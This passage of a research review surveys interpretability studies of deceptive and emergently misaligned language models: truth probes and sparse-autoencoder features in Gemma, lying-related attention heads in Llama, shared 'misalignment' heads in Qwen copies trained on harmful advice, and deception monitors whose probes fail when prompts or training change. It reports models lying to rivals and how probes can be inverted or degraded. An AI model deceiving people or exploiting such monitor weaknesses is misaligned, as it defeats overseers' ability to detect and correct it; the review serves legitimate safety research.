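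A model trained on sound financial advice might well produce the same words, so an auditor would still have to test whether the advice is bad. The traces may also be unusually clear because the training data was so narrow, since mixing unrelated text into it mostly removed them. AI companies usually train on far more varied data, so finding no trace would be weak evidence that a released model is safe.

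### A truth probe and the features behind the answer

Researchers can look for deception without a word list by using a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* tested how much such a probe reveals about what Gemma 2 9B uses when it judges factual statements after an instruction to answer falsely. The probe, at layer 20, separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

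The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity at that layer into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and once by how much a small change in each feature affected the gap between the logits of "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. The researchers then removed different groups of features and counted how many answers changed.

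| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 13% |
| 54 features near the top of both rankings | 27% |
| Features near the top of the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18% |

Removing the whole direction changed 18 per cent of answers, so the probe had found something the model uses. A feature's closeness to that direction does not by itself show that the feature matters. Selecting features by how active they were as well as how close largely fixed this problem. Removing 16 features chosen that way also changed about 18 per cent of answers.

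The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of answers and probe-only features 8.5 per cent, while random features still changed 1 per cent.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about deception than its setting suggests. In a test with 800 statements, removing shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, so the intervention didn't make the model honest. But Gemma had initially answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which left few "False" answers to change. A model that lied consistently would answer "True" only to false statements. Gemma may instead have had a general tendency to answer "True", which the removed features helped to maintain. The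 study covers only one model, one layer and a task with two possible answers, so the 12 per cent overlap isn't a general estimate of how far probes and models diverge.

### Heads traced by their effects

Researchers can also choose attention heads without reading any words from them. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told Llama 2 70B to lie and used probes and activation patching to find the layers that mattered for lying. They then made the model answer honestly by intervening on 46 heads in five layers. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) set heads in Llama 3.1 8B to zero and measured how much this reduced the model's ability to lie. A few heads had a large effect, and most had hardly any.

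Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, applied a similar approach to a broader kind of misconduct. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns harmful behaviour in one narrow area and then misbehaves in unrelated ones. Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. For each copy, they traced the heads as follows:

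1. Take 50 prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless response. Subtract the average activity on the harmless responses from the average on the harmful ones. The result is the misalignment direction.
2. Run the original model on the same prompts, but give one head the output it has in the misaligned copy.
3. Measure how far this turns the residual stream at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction:

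   score = cos(h_patched, v) − cos(h_original, v)

Here h is the stream at the last token of the prompt and v is the direction. The method repeats these steps for all 368 heads before that layer and keeps the five with the highest average scores.

Heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18 were in the top five for all three copies. Three independent random choices of five heads would almost never share even one, but the copies weren't independent. They started from the same model and were trained with the same random seed, and the directions came from the same 50 pairs of responses, all written by the medical copy. The overlap shows that similar training tends to change similar places in this model, but not that the same would happen in a model with a different starting point.

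#### Replacing the heads

Haseeb and Tahir then let each copy write freely while replacing the outputs of its five selected heads with those of the original model. A separate model judged which responses were coherent and misaligned.

| Training data | Misaligned responses before | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
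| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets from the same layers. Replacing the selected heads produced fewer misaligned responses than replacing any of these sets, and the responses were at least as coherent as before. The intervention restores the outputs the original model would have produced, so it is less disruptive than reversing the outputs of supposedly toxic heads. This is good evidence that the misaligned responses depend on how training changed these heads' outputs as a group.

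The training may not have changed the heads themselves much, though. A head's output also changes when its input from earlier layers changes, so these heads may be passing on a change that began in those layers. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 responses to each. For the medical copy, the advantage over random heads was 10.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.7 to 20.2.

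To test whether the three shared heads play similar roles in each copy, the researchers moved the heads' outputs from one copy to another. They measured how strongly each copy preferred a harmful response to a harmless one, without letting it write freely. On average, outputs from another copy restored 59 to 119 per cent of the effect of the copy's own outputs. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable between copies, but this doesn't show that they perform the same computation.

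The evidence doesn't justify calling them "misalignment heads". Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the misalignment direction may also reflect differences in style or content. Replacing the heads changed the score on a maths test by at most one question out of 30, and hardly affected a copy of the model trained on good medical advice. These checks are too limited to show that the heads affect only misconduct. The heads also exist in the original model, where they presumably do something useful.

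### Does a monitor need a cause?

Someone who wants to catch deception might argue that a monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies lying, whether or not the model uses that signal. A smoke alarm works even though smoke doesn't cause fires. The same argument could defend a safety audit that relies on the words in the Jacobian lens.

*AgentDecept* (2026) gives the reply some support. The researchers collected transcripts in which Gemini models worked as agents and sometimes falsified information. They fed these transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activity. The probe for falsification had a 0.979 probability of ranking a random deceptive case above a random honest one. The activity it read was informative even though it can't have caused the deception, which had happened in another model.

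A probe that scores 0.979 can still be an unreliable alarm. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive transcripts when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when that rate was 1 per cent. If an honest agent takes 20 turns per transcript, and each turn has an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, about a third of its transcripts would contain at least one.

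#### When the inputs change

A monitor also has to work on inputs unlike those in its training. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly this can fail. In a simple game, a model learns a secret value of 0 or 1. It earns a reward for telling an ally the truth and for telling a rival the opposite. If the secret value is 1, the labels are:

| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
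| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Rewarded answer | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who trains a truth probe only on honest conversations will use the cases with allies. There, the true value and the rewarded answer are always the same, so the training data can't determine which of the two the probe detects. With rivals they are always opposite, and therefore

score for the rewarded answer = 1 − score for the true value

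Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 at detecting the truth in conversations with rivals, so it ranked nearly every case the wrong way round. Its reading would usually match the model's answer, so a monitor that compared the two would usually raise no alarm. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, which shows that the true value could still be read. But that probe had more training examples, including some correctly labelled lies.

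Changing the instructions alone can cause the same failure. With one set of instructions, two probes on Llama 3.1 8B both scored perfectly on honest cases, but on the same dishonest cases one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. Testing on more honest conversations would not have shown which probe to trust.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that, across 2,000 deception probes, the system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, far more than the training data or the layer. Probes matched to a particular type of deception did better than any single probe for all types, which helps a company that knows which type to expect.

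#### When the model changes

Further training can also break a probe, even if nobody trains the model to evade it. Jayabahu cites Taufeeque and colleagues' study of four models, in which reinforcement learning that never targeted the probes lowered their average score on unfamiliar material to 0.376. That is worse than guessing, although the scores varied widely.

Knowing whether a model's lies depend on the signal would help a monitor, because training can remove a signal that only accompanies the lies and leave the lies unchanged. If the lies depend on the signal, training that removes it should also make the model lie less. The model could still lie through a backup route that doesn't use the signal, but researchers can look for such routes.

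The direction that best detects a behaviour may not be the best one for controlling it. Jayabahu steered a version of Gemma instructed to lie to rivals, and measured how often it told the truth when the secret value was 1. Across different steering strengths, this rate ranged from 37 to 52 per cent with the more accurate probe's direction, and from 16 to 93 per cent with the less accurate probe's. As with other steering experiments, neither result shows that the model normally uses that direction. The more accurate probe may also have been reading a copy of the secret value, which was stated in the prompt. A real monitor would often have to detect lies about facts that the prompt doesn't contain.

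A company can reduce these risks by keeping the probe fixed and retesting it after each round of training, on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ. This requires correctly labelled examples of the model lying, which a company may not have if it has never caught the model in a lie.
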